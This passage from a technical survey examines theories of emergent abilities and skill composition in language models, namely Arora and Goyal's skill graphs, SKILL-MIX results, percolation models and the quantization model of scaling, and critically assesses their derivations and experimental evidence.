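The main corollary is that if the loss falls by a factor of *k′*, the guarantee that previously held for single skills holds for groups of *k′* skills.

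The proof is easiest to follow for pairs of skills. Halving the loss halves the share of mistaken texts, from θ to θ/2. If the texts are then joined at random in twos, and a double text counts as mistaken when either half is, at most a fraction θ of the double texts are mistaken. Each double text contains 2*k* randomly drawn skills, which form *k* random pairs. The network linking double texts to pairs of skills therefore has the same *k* and θ as the original network linking texts to single skills, so Theorem 8 gives the same result for pairs as for single skills.

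Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in both parameters and training tokens roughly halves the excess loss. Pairs therefore follow single skills after one such step, groups of four after two, and groups of eight after three. Each step takes about a hundred times as much computation. For texts with eight skills each, Theorem 8 gives these ceilings on the error rate, which hold for at least 80% of the skills or groups:

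| Parameters and tokens | Texts with mistakes | Single skills | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
| 10 times | 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 100 times | 5% | 17% | 31% | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 2.5% | 9% | 17% | 31% |

The ceilings fall steadily, with no sudden drop. Arora and Goyal accept that most abilities improve gradually with scale and prefer the term "slow emergence". Two later papers, *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) and *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), also model links between skills and texts. They derive a threshold at which these links join many skills into one connected network.

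The theory does explain competence on combinations of skills that the model has never seen. If there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on ten billion tokens is good at most of them individually, then after three tenfold increases in data, a model trained on ten trillion tokens should be as good at most groups of eight skills as the first model was at single skills. There are about 10²⁷ such groups, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

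The theory predicts graded behaviour in small models. They should already combine skills, but fewer at a time than larger models, and the number should double with each step up in scale.

But that forecast goes further than the proof. As Arora and Goyal stress, the corollary gives only a lower bound, so a model may be competent even where the corollary doesn't guarantee it. The bound is also loose. By the paper's definition, every text that tests single skills also tests pairs, so the average error rate is the same for both at every scale. If a model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, at most a fifth of pairs can therefore have an error rate above 25%, which is tighter than the 31% in the table. The delay between competence on single skills and on pairs comes from the method of proof. The two skills in a pair may also belong to different halves of a joined text, so the corollary doesn't show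 that the model can use them together on one problem.

### SKILL-MIX

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Arora and Goyal, tests whether larger models actually combine more skills. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test draws *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a sensible passage on the topic that shows all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. Every skill is listed on Wikipedia, so each one should appear in any model's training data, but most of the combinations should not.

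Each model had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and the best try counted. With GPT-4 as the grader, the models earned full marks this often:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
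| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

The results broadly fit the forecast, since the weaker models could combine two skills at least occasionally and the stronger ones could combine more. But full marks are all-or-nothing. As the number of requested skills rose from two to six, GPT-4's rate of full marks fell from 94% to 29%, while the average share of the requested skills it showed fell only from 96% to 84%. The choice of grader matters even more. On three skills, LLaMA-2 70B earned full marks 2% of the time when GPT-4 graded its answers and 47% of the time when it graded its own, though the self-graded sample was smaller. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 the more reliable grader.

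These results can't test the doubling rule. The three LLaMA-2 models all trained on the same two trillion tokens, and by the Chinchilla law, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters without more data cuts the excess loss by a factor of only 1.4. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. Comparing different families doesn't help either, because Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse on pairs than Xwin-LM, with 70 billion.

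There is better evidence that models can combine skills in ways they did not see in training. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the passage mentioned its name. GPT-4 still earned full marks on 12% of five-skill tasks and 8% of six-skill tasks. They used the frequency of the skills and topics in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, to estimate that such a collection could cover at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. If so, more than a third of GPT-4's five-skill successes and nearly all its six-skill successes were new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4's undisclosed training text resembles RedPajama.

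### Learning to combine from a few examples

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, found that a little extra training can greatly improve a model's ability to combine skills, which suggests that scale alone does not set how many it can combine. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. They then tested the models on combinations of skills that had appeared only in the single-skill texts. The share of three-skill tasks earning full marks rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA-2 and from 8% to 49% for Mistral. On four-skill tasks, which neither model had practised, it rose from 1% to 9% for LLaMA-2 and from 1% to 26% for Mistral.

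Better single skills do not explain the gain. When the researchers trained LLaMA-2 on single-skill texts alone, its score on single skills rose from 52% to 87%, yet its score on pairs of literary and rhetorical skills stayed about the same, at 15%. Multiplying the single-skill scores would have predicted 76%. But the same training raised Mistral's score on such pairs from 18% to 43%.

The four-skill gains also lie outside the theory, which covers only groups no larger than the number of skills in a training text. LLaMA-2 reached a four-skill score of 11% after training on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, but only 1% after training on 10,000 texts with one or two. This result better fits another of the theory's predictions, that models learn more from complex texts, although the theory compares texts at equal loss and the experiment did not.

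The fine-tuning result makes small models less reliable as a warning, because a model that fails to combine three skills today may succeed after training on a few thousand examples, with no increase in size. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model needs any examples of combined skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers) extended a model's ability to chain arithmetic problems only if earlier training had included two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the separate parts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), by contrast, cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions one at a time and reinforcement learning then helped them acquire combinations they had never seen.

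How a model learns a skill may determine whether that skill combines with others. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught frozen models new skills by adding trainable entries to the models' vocabularies. Every training example required the new skill, and the data mixed it with various skills the model already had. Entries trained separately then worked together without further training, both on digit puzzles and on SKILL-MIX. Frozen weights alone therefore do not prevent skills from combining, although the soft prompts described earlier, which also left the model's weights unchanged, failed when two skills had to work in one call.

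### Which skills, and in what arrangement

The theory treats all groups of the same size alike. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, the arrangement of the operations matters as well as their number. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, their models could also solve many puzzles with five or six and use patterns held back from training. But with four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when its final division had two numbers on each side, and only 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three, although both patterns use three operations. The researchers suggest that the second is harder because the model must commit to the division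 before it has written the complicated part.

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SKILL-MIX with Arora among its authors, tested models on chains of two to ten steps from different fields, where a mathematical result might feed into a schedule. All twelve models did worse on average when they used a skill in a chain than when they used it alone. The drop was 4.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 for GPT-5.5. Among the Qwen3 models, it shrank with size, from 12.6 points at 4 billion parameters to 9.3 at 8 billion and 7.7 at 32 billion.

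A ladder would suggest this kind of gradual improvement, but a chain's difficulty also depended on the order of its skills. The hardest switch was from planning to extracting information, and models often kept using the previous step's skill when the next step called for another. Training again made a large difference. Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for naming the right skill at each step, as well as for correct answers, raised its score on the chained tasks from 34% to 68%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 70%.

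### What the theory takes for granted

The proof assumes random links, which real text does not have. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes skills that occur in clusters, with a few common combinations and many rare ones. Adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised a model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, from −23 to 24. This jump is sharp, but it comes from a change in the content of the training data that might hardly show up in the loss on ordinary text.

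Arora and Goyal allow for some clustering by dividing language into separate bodies of text, such as news, mathematics and code, each with its own random links. The overall loss is then a weighted average, and the theory doesn't predict how fast the loss falls in each part, so abrupt jumps remain possible. If a specialised subject makes up 1% of all text, a model could misunderstand all of it while its overall share of mistakes fell from 20% to 2.5%, and then learn the subject abruptly with only a small further drop in the total. Even within one body of text, the 20% of skills that the table leaves out could also be learned abruptly. The theory predicts steady improvement for most skills taken together, but a developer worried about one hazardous ability cannot assume that it is among them.

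The theory also assumes the scaling laws. It doesn't explain how training lowers the loss or what changes inside the network, so it identifies no internal precursor to look for. Its guarantees cover multiple-choice questions on texts like those in training, whereas SKILL-MIX tests writing, so even good results on SKILL-MIX support the theory only indirectly.

Liu and colleagues compared the internal activity that different tasks produced in the checkpoints described earlier. They then used the learning curves of similar tasks to estimate the curve of a composite task they had left out. The estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. They are not forecasts, because they rely on other tasks' scores at the same checkpoints. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the estimates, the average error in estimated accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points,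 so the curves of other composite tasks contained information that the simple tasks' curves did not.

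## Percolation: when scattered knowledge connects

Suppose a model has read about tall men, tall lawyers and stoic lawyers, but never about a stoic man. It could still infer that "stoic man" makes sense, because men and lawyers share the property "tall" and lawyers can be stoic. No such chain leads from "telephone" to "stoic". Percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join things into clusters, explains why chains like this can suddenly become common. With few links, almost every chain is short. Past a critical density of links, one huge cluster forms, and a model that can follow its links could handle many combinations it has never seen.

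Arora and Goyal's skill graph also has two sides, but they used it to count errors. Tracing paths through the graph instead gives a threshold, which their theory lacks, and a formula for where it lies.

### The giant cluster

Take *E* entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and *K* properties, such as "tall", and link each of the *EK* possible pairs at random with probability *p*. Now start at one entity and follow its links. They lead to about *pK* properties, and each property leads on to about *pE* other entities. A round trip therefore multiplies the number of entities by p²EK. If this number is below one, the search soon runs out of new entities, and every cluster stays small. If it is above one, the search can keep growing until it has reached a sizeable share of the graph, the giant cluster. The percolation threshold is where p²EK = 1, so

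p = 1/√(EK)

Since there are *EK* possible pairs, the graph has about √(EK) links at the threshold. With 100 entities and 10,000 properties, the threshold is 1,000 links out of a million possible ones. With four times as many properties, there are four million possible links, but the threshold only doubles, to 2,000.

The size of the giant cluster follows from a similar argument. An entity lies outside it only if none of the entity's links leads into it. If *x* is the share of entities inside and *y* the share of properties, then x = 1 − exp(−pKy) and y = 1 − exp(−pEx). For a large graph with the proportions of the example, these equations give:

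| Links, relative to the threshold | Entities in the giant cluster | Properties in it | Pairs it connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 times | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 times | 83% | 12% | 10% |
| 2.0 times | 97% | 18% | 17% |

In the example, 2,000 links cover just 0.2% of all pairs directly, yet the giant cluster connects 17% of them.

This transition is continuous. Just past the threshold, the giant cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links, so its size curve bends sharply at the threshold but doesn't jump. The share of connected pairs rises even more slowly at first, because both members of a pair have to be in the cluster.

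### An artificial language with ten classes

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, looked for this transition in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They first redefined emergence, calling an ability emergent only if performance on a task improves discontinuously, several tasks improve at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the model learning some general regularity in the data. The first condition fits a percolation theory poorly, because in such a theory only the slope of the performance curve jumps. The 2024 preprint of the paper required only "nonlinear" improvement, which fits better.

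Researchers can test these conditions with an artificial language. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody has conclusively shown that large models' emergent abilities don't depend on memorised answers or shortcuts. In an artificial language, researchers know every rule and can calculate which combinations the model has probably seen.

This language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any entity could take any property of its class, but the training text included only 15% of these valid pairs, chosen at random. Some sentences described an entity, and others connected a subject and an object through a verb. The model was trained to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences around given words. Each training step used 128 fresh sentences, so sentences rarely repeated.

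Training went through three phases. After about 100 steps, the model wrote grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to doing so almost perfectly. Shortly afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on building sentences both jumped. The loss on the individual tasks fell at the same points, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jumps. But the model still matched entities with descriptive properties slightly more than 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. This score began to rise at around 10,000 steps, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and scores on the other two tasks rose again after a slight delay.

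The joint jump near 1,000 steps is the best example of emergence as the paper defines it, but Lubana and colleagues don't use percolation to explain it. They apply percolation only to the third phase, where the curve bends upwards.

They argue that the model was inferring unseen pairs by then. By their estimate, memorising pairs would give a score of about 15% at 10,000 steps, with 10% from guessing and 5% from remembered pairs. Under their formula, even a model that remembered every pair in the training text would score at most 25%, but the actual score reached 30 to 35%. This is good evidence of inference if the test pairs are a random sample of the valid ones. In free writing, however, the model chooses its own pairs, so it could exceed 25% by repeating pairs it remembers.

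### A square-root law and a missed date

If each training step adds new links at a steady rate, the third phase should begin after a number of steps proportional to √K. Lubana and colleagues varied K, the number of properties, from 14,800 to 38,800. When they plotted each score against the number of steps divided by √K, the points where the curves bent upwards lined up. The number of properties did not affect when the model learned grammar or the matching of verbs, as expected if these are separate regularities. The square-root law also held with 1,800 entities and with two classes instead of ten.

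This supports the theory, but only over a narrow range. The largest language had 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the predicted delay was only a factor of 1.6. The researchers judged the alignment from plots, and for one measure the preprint reports a best exponent between 0.5 and 1, though closer to 0.5. They also could not measure the theory's order parameter, the size of the largest cluster the model had learned, so they relied on scores that should rise with it.

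The theory also predicts when the transition should happen, but the prediction is far too early. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links. Dividing the language into ten classes doesn't change this total, because each class needs about 400. About a quarter of the sentences were descriptive, so a batch of 128 contained roughly 32 pairs. The model would have seen 4,000 different pairs after about 130 steps, when it had only just learned the grammar, but the third phase began at around 10,000 steps.

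Perhaps a pair has to appear several times before the model learns it. Lubana and colleagues assume four appearances in their estimate of memorisation, and the same assumption moves the threshold to about 7,300 steps, close to what they observed. But because pairs that have appeared four times accumulate slowly at first and then much faster, the threshold would grow roughly as *K* to the power 0.85 over the tested range, not as its square root. This simple version of the theory can therefore match either the observed timing or the square-root law, but not both.

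### Unscrambling followed a different law

Unscrambling descriptive sentences also depends on knowing which properties belong to which entities, so it should have followed the same law. Instead, the point where it began to improve scaled as *K* to the power 1.5. Over the tested range, this delayed improvement by a factor of 4.2 instead of the predicted 1.6. The preprint also located this point by fitting two straight lines to each curve and finding where they meet. That gave an exponent of 1.4, so the method of reading the plots does not explain the discrepancy.

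When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent for unscrambling accuracy rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching properties stayed at 0.5. With two classes, the unscrambling exponent was 1.5 again. They have no explanation for any of these values. In the main text of the preprint, they note that the exponent seems sensitive to other features of the language, but the main text of the conference version omits this.

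They suggest that the model needs extra time to build the circuit that does the unscrambling. A fixed amount of extra time can't explain this, because adding a constant to the wait would make it grow more slowly with *K*, not faster. The extra time would have to increase steeply with the number of properties, and the percolation model doesn't account for such an increase.

The exponent also differed between measures within the unscrambling task. Two measures of how highly the model ranked valid properties lined up at an exponent of about 0.5, while the probability it gave to the whole correct sentence lined up at 2. The model may have learned which words go together roughly on the schedule percolation predicts, but been unable to use this knowledge for unscrambling until much later. If so, a developer who calculated the threshold from the data would have expected the useful ability far too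 early.

### Skills connected by paths

In the theory of Lubana and colleagues, links accumulate during training, and model size plays no role. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Nayak and Varshney, applies percolation to scale. In this theory, a model first learns concepts from texts. It can learn a concept from a text if it already knows all the other concepts in that text, so each new concept can make more texts understandable. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. From these assumptions, Nayak and Varshney prove that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget grows, as in the Chinchilla models.

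Skills rely on concepts, and two skills are directly linked if enough different pairs of their concepts appear together in the training texts. The key assumption is that combining skills is transitive, meaning that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. The model can therefore do a task if paths of these links connect all the skills the task needs.

With *S* skills of the same level, a giant cluster appears when the probability of a link passes 1/S, meaning an average of one link per skill. Above that point, the share γ of skills in the cluster satisfies γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ), and a task that needs *m* skills has a success rate of at least γ to the power *m*. For a task with five skills, this gives:

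| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant cluster | Success rate, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

So percolation sets a starting point, but the score then stays low for a while longer because the task requires several skills at once, much as in the theory of multiplied subskills.

More computing power means more training text, more skills that appear together and more links between them, so the average number of links per skill passes one at a particular compute budget. Advanced skills reach this threshold later because they need more shared pairs of concepts and their prerequisites must already belong to the giant cluster one level down. Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with 100 levels of 1,000 skills each. Accuracy rises almost vertically on a task that uses a single level and follows a smooth S-curve on a task that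 draws on many levels around the middle. If the skills fall into three separate groups of levels, accuracy rises, goes flat and rises again.

These flat stretches are the "plateaus" of the title. A benchmark score that has stopped improving may therefore rise again when the harder skills connect, or it may stay flat permanently. Nobody could tell which without knowing the levels of the skills the benchmark requires.

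The thresholds in this theory come from parameters its authors chose, not from trained models. Transitivity is also doubtful, because models that fail to combine two skills directly, as in the soft-prompt experiments described earlier, would probably do no better on pairs connected only through a third skill.

### A fixed property of the data

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, applies the same mathematics to the space of possible inputs. Each input is a point on a grid with many dimensions, and a link joins two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Writing a sonnet and choosing a chess move call for different rules, so they would probably lie in different clusters. Here the density of links shows how far each rule carries over to similar inputs. This density is a property of the subject matter, so training doesn't move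 it towards the threshold.

At or below the threshold density, the data consist of many separate clusters. Brill identifies these with the quanta of another theory, which are discrete skills that a model learns one by one. Above the threshold, a single cluster dominates, and the model's task is to approximate one complicated function more and more closely.

Exactly at the threshold, in six or more dimensions, the size of the *k*th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², so the tenth largest is a hundredth the size of the largest. If a model learns the large clusters first and each is easy to learn, the remaining loss falls in proportion to 1/N as the model's capacity *N* grows, or 1/√D as the number of training examples *D* grows. These scaling laws have no critical size, since a larger model just learns more of the smaller clusters.

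Brill's experiments used artificial data from simulated percolation clusters, so they tested the derivation but not the claim that natural data have this structure. Measured scaling-law exponents are often around 0.1, far below one, but Brill measures capacity in effective degrees of freedom and leaves open how these relate to a network's parameters.

In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) assume that the data sit at the threshold. They build artificial datasets in which each cluster divides into smaller ones, and show that linear probes can read this hierarchy from the activity of trained networks. This makes the model useful for testing interpretability tools, whether or not real text has the same structure.

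Scaling laws by themselves are weak evidence for Brill's account. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), models learned to predict random walks on random graphs, where each step of a walk follows a random link. The graphs had no power laws in their links or spectrum, yet the models' loss followed scaling laws. One graph had 50,000 nodes and two million links, an average of 80 per node, so it was far above its percolation threshold.

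### Short chains before long ones

If training does add links to a graph, as Lubana and colleagues suppose, there should be clear precursors. Clusters grow well before a giant one appears. A direct link is a pair the model has seen, a path of three links allows a simple inference such as "stoic man", and longer paths allow more distant ones. In the example with 100 entities and 10,000 properties, the average number of properties at each distance from an entity is:

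| Links in the graph | 1 link away | 3 links away | 5 links away | 7 links away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 800 | 8 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 (threshold) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 17 | 25 | 36 |

Below the threshold, each extra step in a chain of inference adds fewer properties than the step before, while above it each adds more. A small model or early checkpoint should therefore manage some short inferences but fail at almost all long ones. Only a test that sorts its questions by chain length would reveal this graded behaviour.

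The average cluster size can also be used to forecast the threshold. If the graph has a fraction *c* of the links it needs to percolate, the cluster around a typical entity contains about 1/(1 − c²) entities. That is 1.3 at half the threshold, 2.8 at 80% and 5.3 at 90%. The inverse of this size, 1 − c², is a straight line when plotted against the square of the number of links, and it reaches zero at the threshold. Extending the line from two or three early measurements could predict where a large graph will percolate. In a finite graph, the average cluster size, excluding the largest cluster, peaks near the threshold, and *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) uses this peak to locate the transition.

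This argument assumes that a model can follow chains of any length. The number of properties exactly three links away grows as the cube of the number of links, both below and above the threshold, so a model limited to short chains would improve smoothly. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping to percolation is exact only for unlimited inference steps. Their transformer had just two layers, so it probably could not follow very long chains in a single pass. Training might instead bring related entities together gradually, so that the model never has to follow the whole chain at once.

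Small graphs also blur the transition. In a random graph with *n* nodes, the rounded region around the threshold has a relative width of roughly *n*^(−1/3), which is about 10% for a thousand nodes and 1% for a million. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) likens the resulting curve to a sigmoid, the smooth S shape that statisticians often fit to gradual rises.

The square-root formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to be linked, but real text mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely. Heavily linked nodes bring clusters together sooner, but they can also make the giant cluster grow more gradually at first. For example, if the share of nodes with *k* links falls as *k* to the power −3.5, the formula in Lubana and colleagues' paper implies that the cluster grows as the square of the distance past the threshold. A small excess of links then has even less effect, and the curve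 no longer has a corner.

In experiments with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer?", models learn short chains first. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models that had enough practice questions to learn two-step chains still did no better than chance on chains of three and four steps. The amount of practice needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain. But the experiments varied the number of practice questions, not how densely the facts were linked, so the results fit percolation and the simpler idea that long chains are harder to learn equally well.

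*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites results in which models learned to answer new two-step questions only when the training data had more than about 5.4 two-step examples per fact. A widely used set of questions based on Wikipedia has about 0.5. When other researchers raised its ratio to 6.25 by adding links between its facts, models began to answer new two-step questions, though not those built from facts that had never appeared in a two-step example. The ratio of about 5.4 is a threshold in the density of the training data, but it measures examples of combining facts, so even a fully connected set of facts could fall below it.

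### Looking for percolation in real models

Nobody seems to have measured a percolation transition during the training of a natural language model. Lubana and colleagues left it to future work and suggested starting with Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints.

The nearest measurement is of finished models. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, took six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and linked any two tokens whose input vectors were similar enough. Lowering the similarity threshold adds links, so the network can percolate. In a random graph, the largest cluster contains half the nodes once nodes average 1.4 links each. Hu's networks reached that point only when tokens averaged between 6 and 11 links each. Many links joined tokens that differed only in capitals or spaces, but the networks remained fragmented after Hu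 merged these variants.

This result doesn't count against Lubana and colleagues' theory, because these networks link similar tokens rather than known facts, and they don't change during training. But it shows that a formula for random graphs can be wrong by a large factor. If a model's knowledge also forms tight groups, many new links will join things that are already connected, and the giant cluster will appear later than 1/√(EK) predicts.

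To test this directly, researchers would first have to establish which links a model has learned. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the composition of the training data to predict which pieces of knowledge a model of a given size will acquire. Researchers could take the links from these predictions, work out the clusters they form, and compare those clusters with the model's inferences.

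Fitting a curve to the scores is much easier. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) models abilities with a sigmoid that has two parameters, the threshold and the sharpness of the rise. Across 12 abilities, the sigmoid did better in 47 of 48 comparisons, and its predictions for new data were four times as accurate as those of power laws. The complexity of the data accounted for 89% of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics accounted for 76% of the variation in the sharpness. After rescaling, curves from different architectures nearly coincided, with 94% of the variance explained.

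That makes the sigmoid useful for forecasting, but it can't show that percolation causes the jumps. The paper connects the same curve to three mechanisms: percolation, a general theory of phase transitions in finite systems, and random noise that eventually pushes training over a barrier. Multiplying the success rates of independent subskills also produces an S-shaped curve, with no network involved. The overlap between curves from different architectures adds little evidence for percolation, because smooth S-shaped curves tend to look alike once each is shifted and stretched to match.

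Repeated training runs would help more. If noise has to push training over a barrier, runs that differ only in their random seed should jump at widely different times. Percolation in a large graph depends on the total number of links, which hardly varies between runs, so it should produce jumps at nearly the same time. The timing varied little in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, but they used only three seeds.

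The best test would change which links are in the training text while keeping their number the same. One version could add a hundred facts that connect two large clusters, and another a hundred equally common facts within a single cluster. If percolation drives the jump, the first version should suddenly allow inferences between the two clusters, and the second should have little effect. A theory based only on the number of examples or the frequency of each fact would predict about the same improvement from both.

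## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn knowledge in discrete units, starting with the most frequent. These units, called quanta, can be single facts, algorithms or rules of grammar. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, so it learns each one in a jump. The average loss still falls smoothly because the jumps are small and happen at different times.

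### How jumps add up to a smooth curve

The theory rests on three hypotheses. First, predicting text breaks down into discrete skills, called quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Third, how often each quantum is needed follows a power law, with the *k*th most common quantum needed in proportion to k^−(1+α), where α is positive.

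For the derivation, suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. A network with the *n* most common quanta then has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

Σ k^−(1+α), summed over k > n, ≈ n^−α / α

The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned. If α is 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the excess to 40% of its earlier value. The individual jumps are nearly invisible in this average, since the hundredth quantum removes only about 0.4% of the remaining excess. But all the avoidable loss disappears at once on the few tokens that depend on that quantum.

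If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the parameter count *N*, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. A quantum that is a tenth as common then needs a training text ten times as long, and the excess loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of α/(1 + α). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

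### Five hundred small tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem, multitask sparse parity. The network receives 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions among the other 100 bits is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three positions is useless, because the third bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged.

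With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, while the rarest appeared about once in each batch of 20,000. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, most common first, and the average loss followed a power law. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the network's width from 10 to 500 neurons, or the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

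This proves that many jumps can produce a smooth scaling law, but the researchers had built the discrete subtasks and the power law into the data. Even with this setup, a subtask a tenth as common took about 6.5 times as long to learn, not the predicted ten times. The average loss also fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. Quicker learning of rare subtasks explains less than half of that gap, since it alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35.

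### Most tokens improve at several sizes

For natural language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about ten million tokens of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. If each token depended on one quantum, as in the parity problem, the losses should instead have fallen into two groups, solved and unsolved.

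Michaud and colleagues conclude that most tokens depend on many quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. This differs from the theory of multiplied subskills, in which a task fails until the last component works. Their account could also explain why some benchmarks improve gradually and others abruptly. A benchmark's score would rise slowly if the quanta it requires are far apart in the order of learning, and jump if they are close together or if it requires only one.

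Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give a controlled example of a task with two quanta in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by several tasks. A task's own parity determines the answer half the time and otherwise leaves both answers equally likely, so a network that knows only this parity should have a loss of half a bit. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to about that level, levelled off, and fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

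If each token depends on hundreds of quanta, though, the steps would be too small to see, and the curve would look the same as one produced by smooth learning. The many-quanta explanation therefore fits almost any falling curve, so the Pythia result can't count in favour of the theory. Michaud and colleagues say universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. The tokens with a single sharp drop aren't conclusive either, because the researchers had only one training run at each model size, and some of those drops may be noise that would disappear in an average over seeds.

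Later work on language models offers some support. Minniti and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. This shows that models learn some things abruptly, which is a much weaker claim than that everything they learn is discrete.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed how a change in each parameter would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens with similar patterns, because such tokens probably rely on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

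The sizes of the groups give a rough test of the third hypothesis. As the Pythia models get larger, their loss falls with an exponent α of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of 1 + α, or 1.083. The measured exponent was about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but it allows values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Learning ten times as many quanta would cut the excess loss by 9% at the low end of that range and by 64% at the high end. When the researchers ran the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, they got about 1.1. The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that language has the assumed structure.

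### A skill as the product of two weights

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each quantum abruptly, but doesn't explain why. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the abruptness from the fact that a signal in a neural network passes through several layers, so its strength at the output depends on a product of weights.

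Their model has two weights, *a* and *b*, for each skill. Its output on an example is the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, multiplied by *ab*. This product is the skill's strength, *R*, and training should bring it to a target value *S*. If a fraction *p* of the examples need the skill, its share of the loss is ½p(S − ab)². Gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, gives

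da/dt = ηpb(S − ab)

db/dt = ηpa(S − ab)

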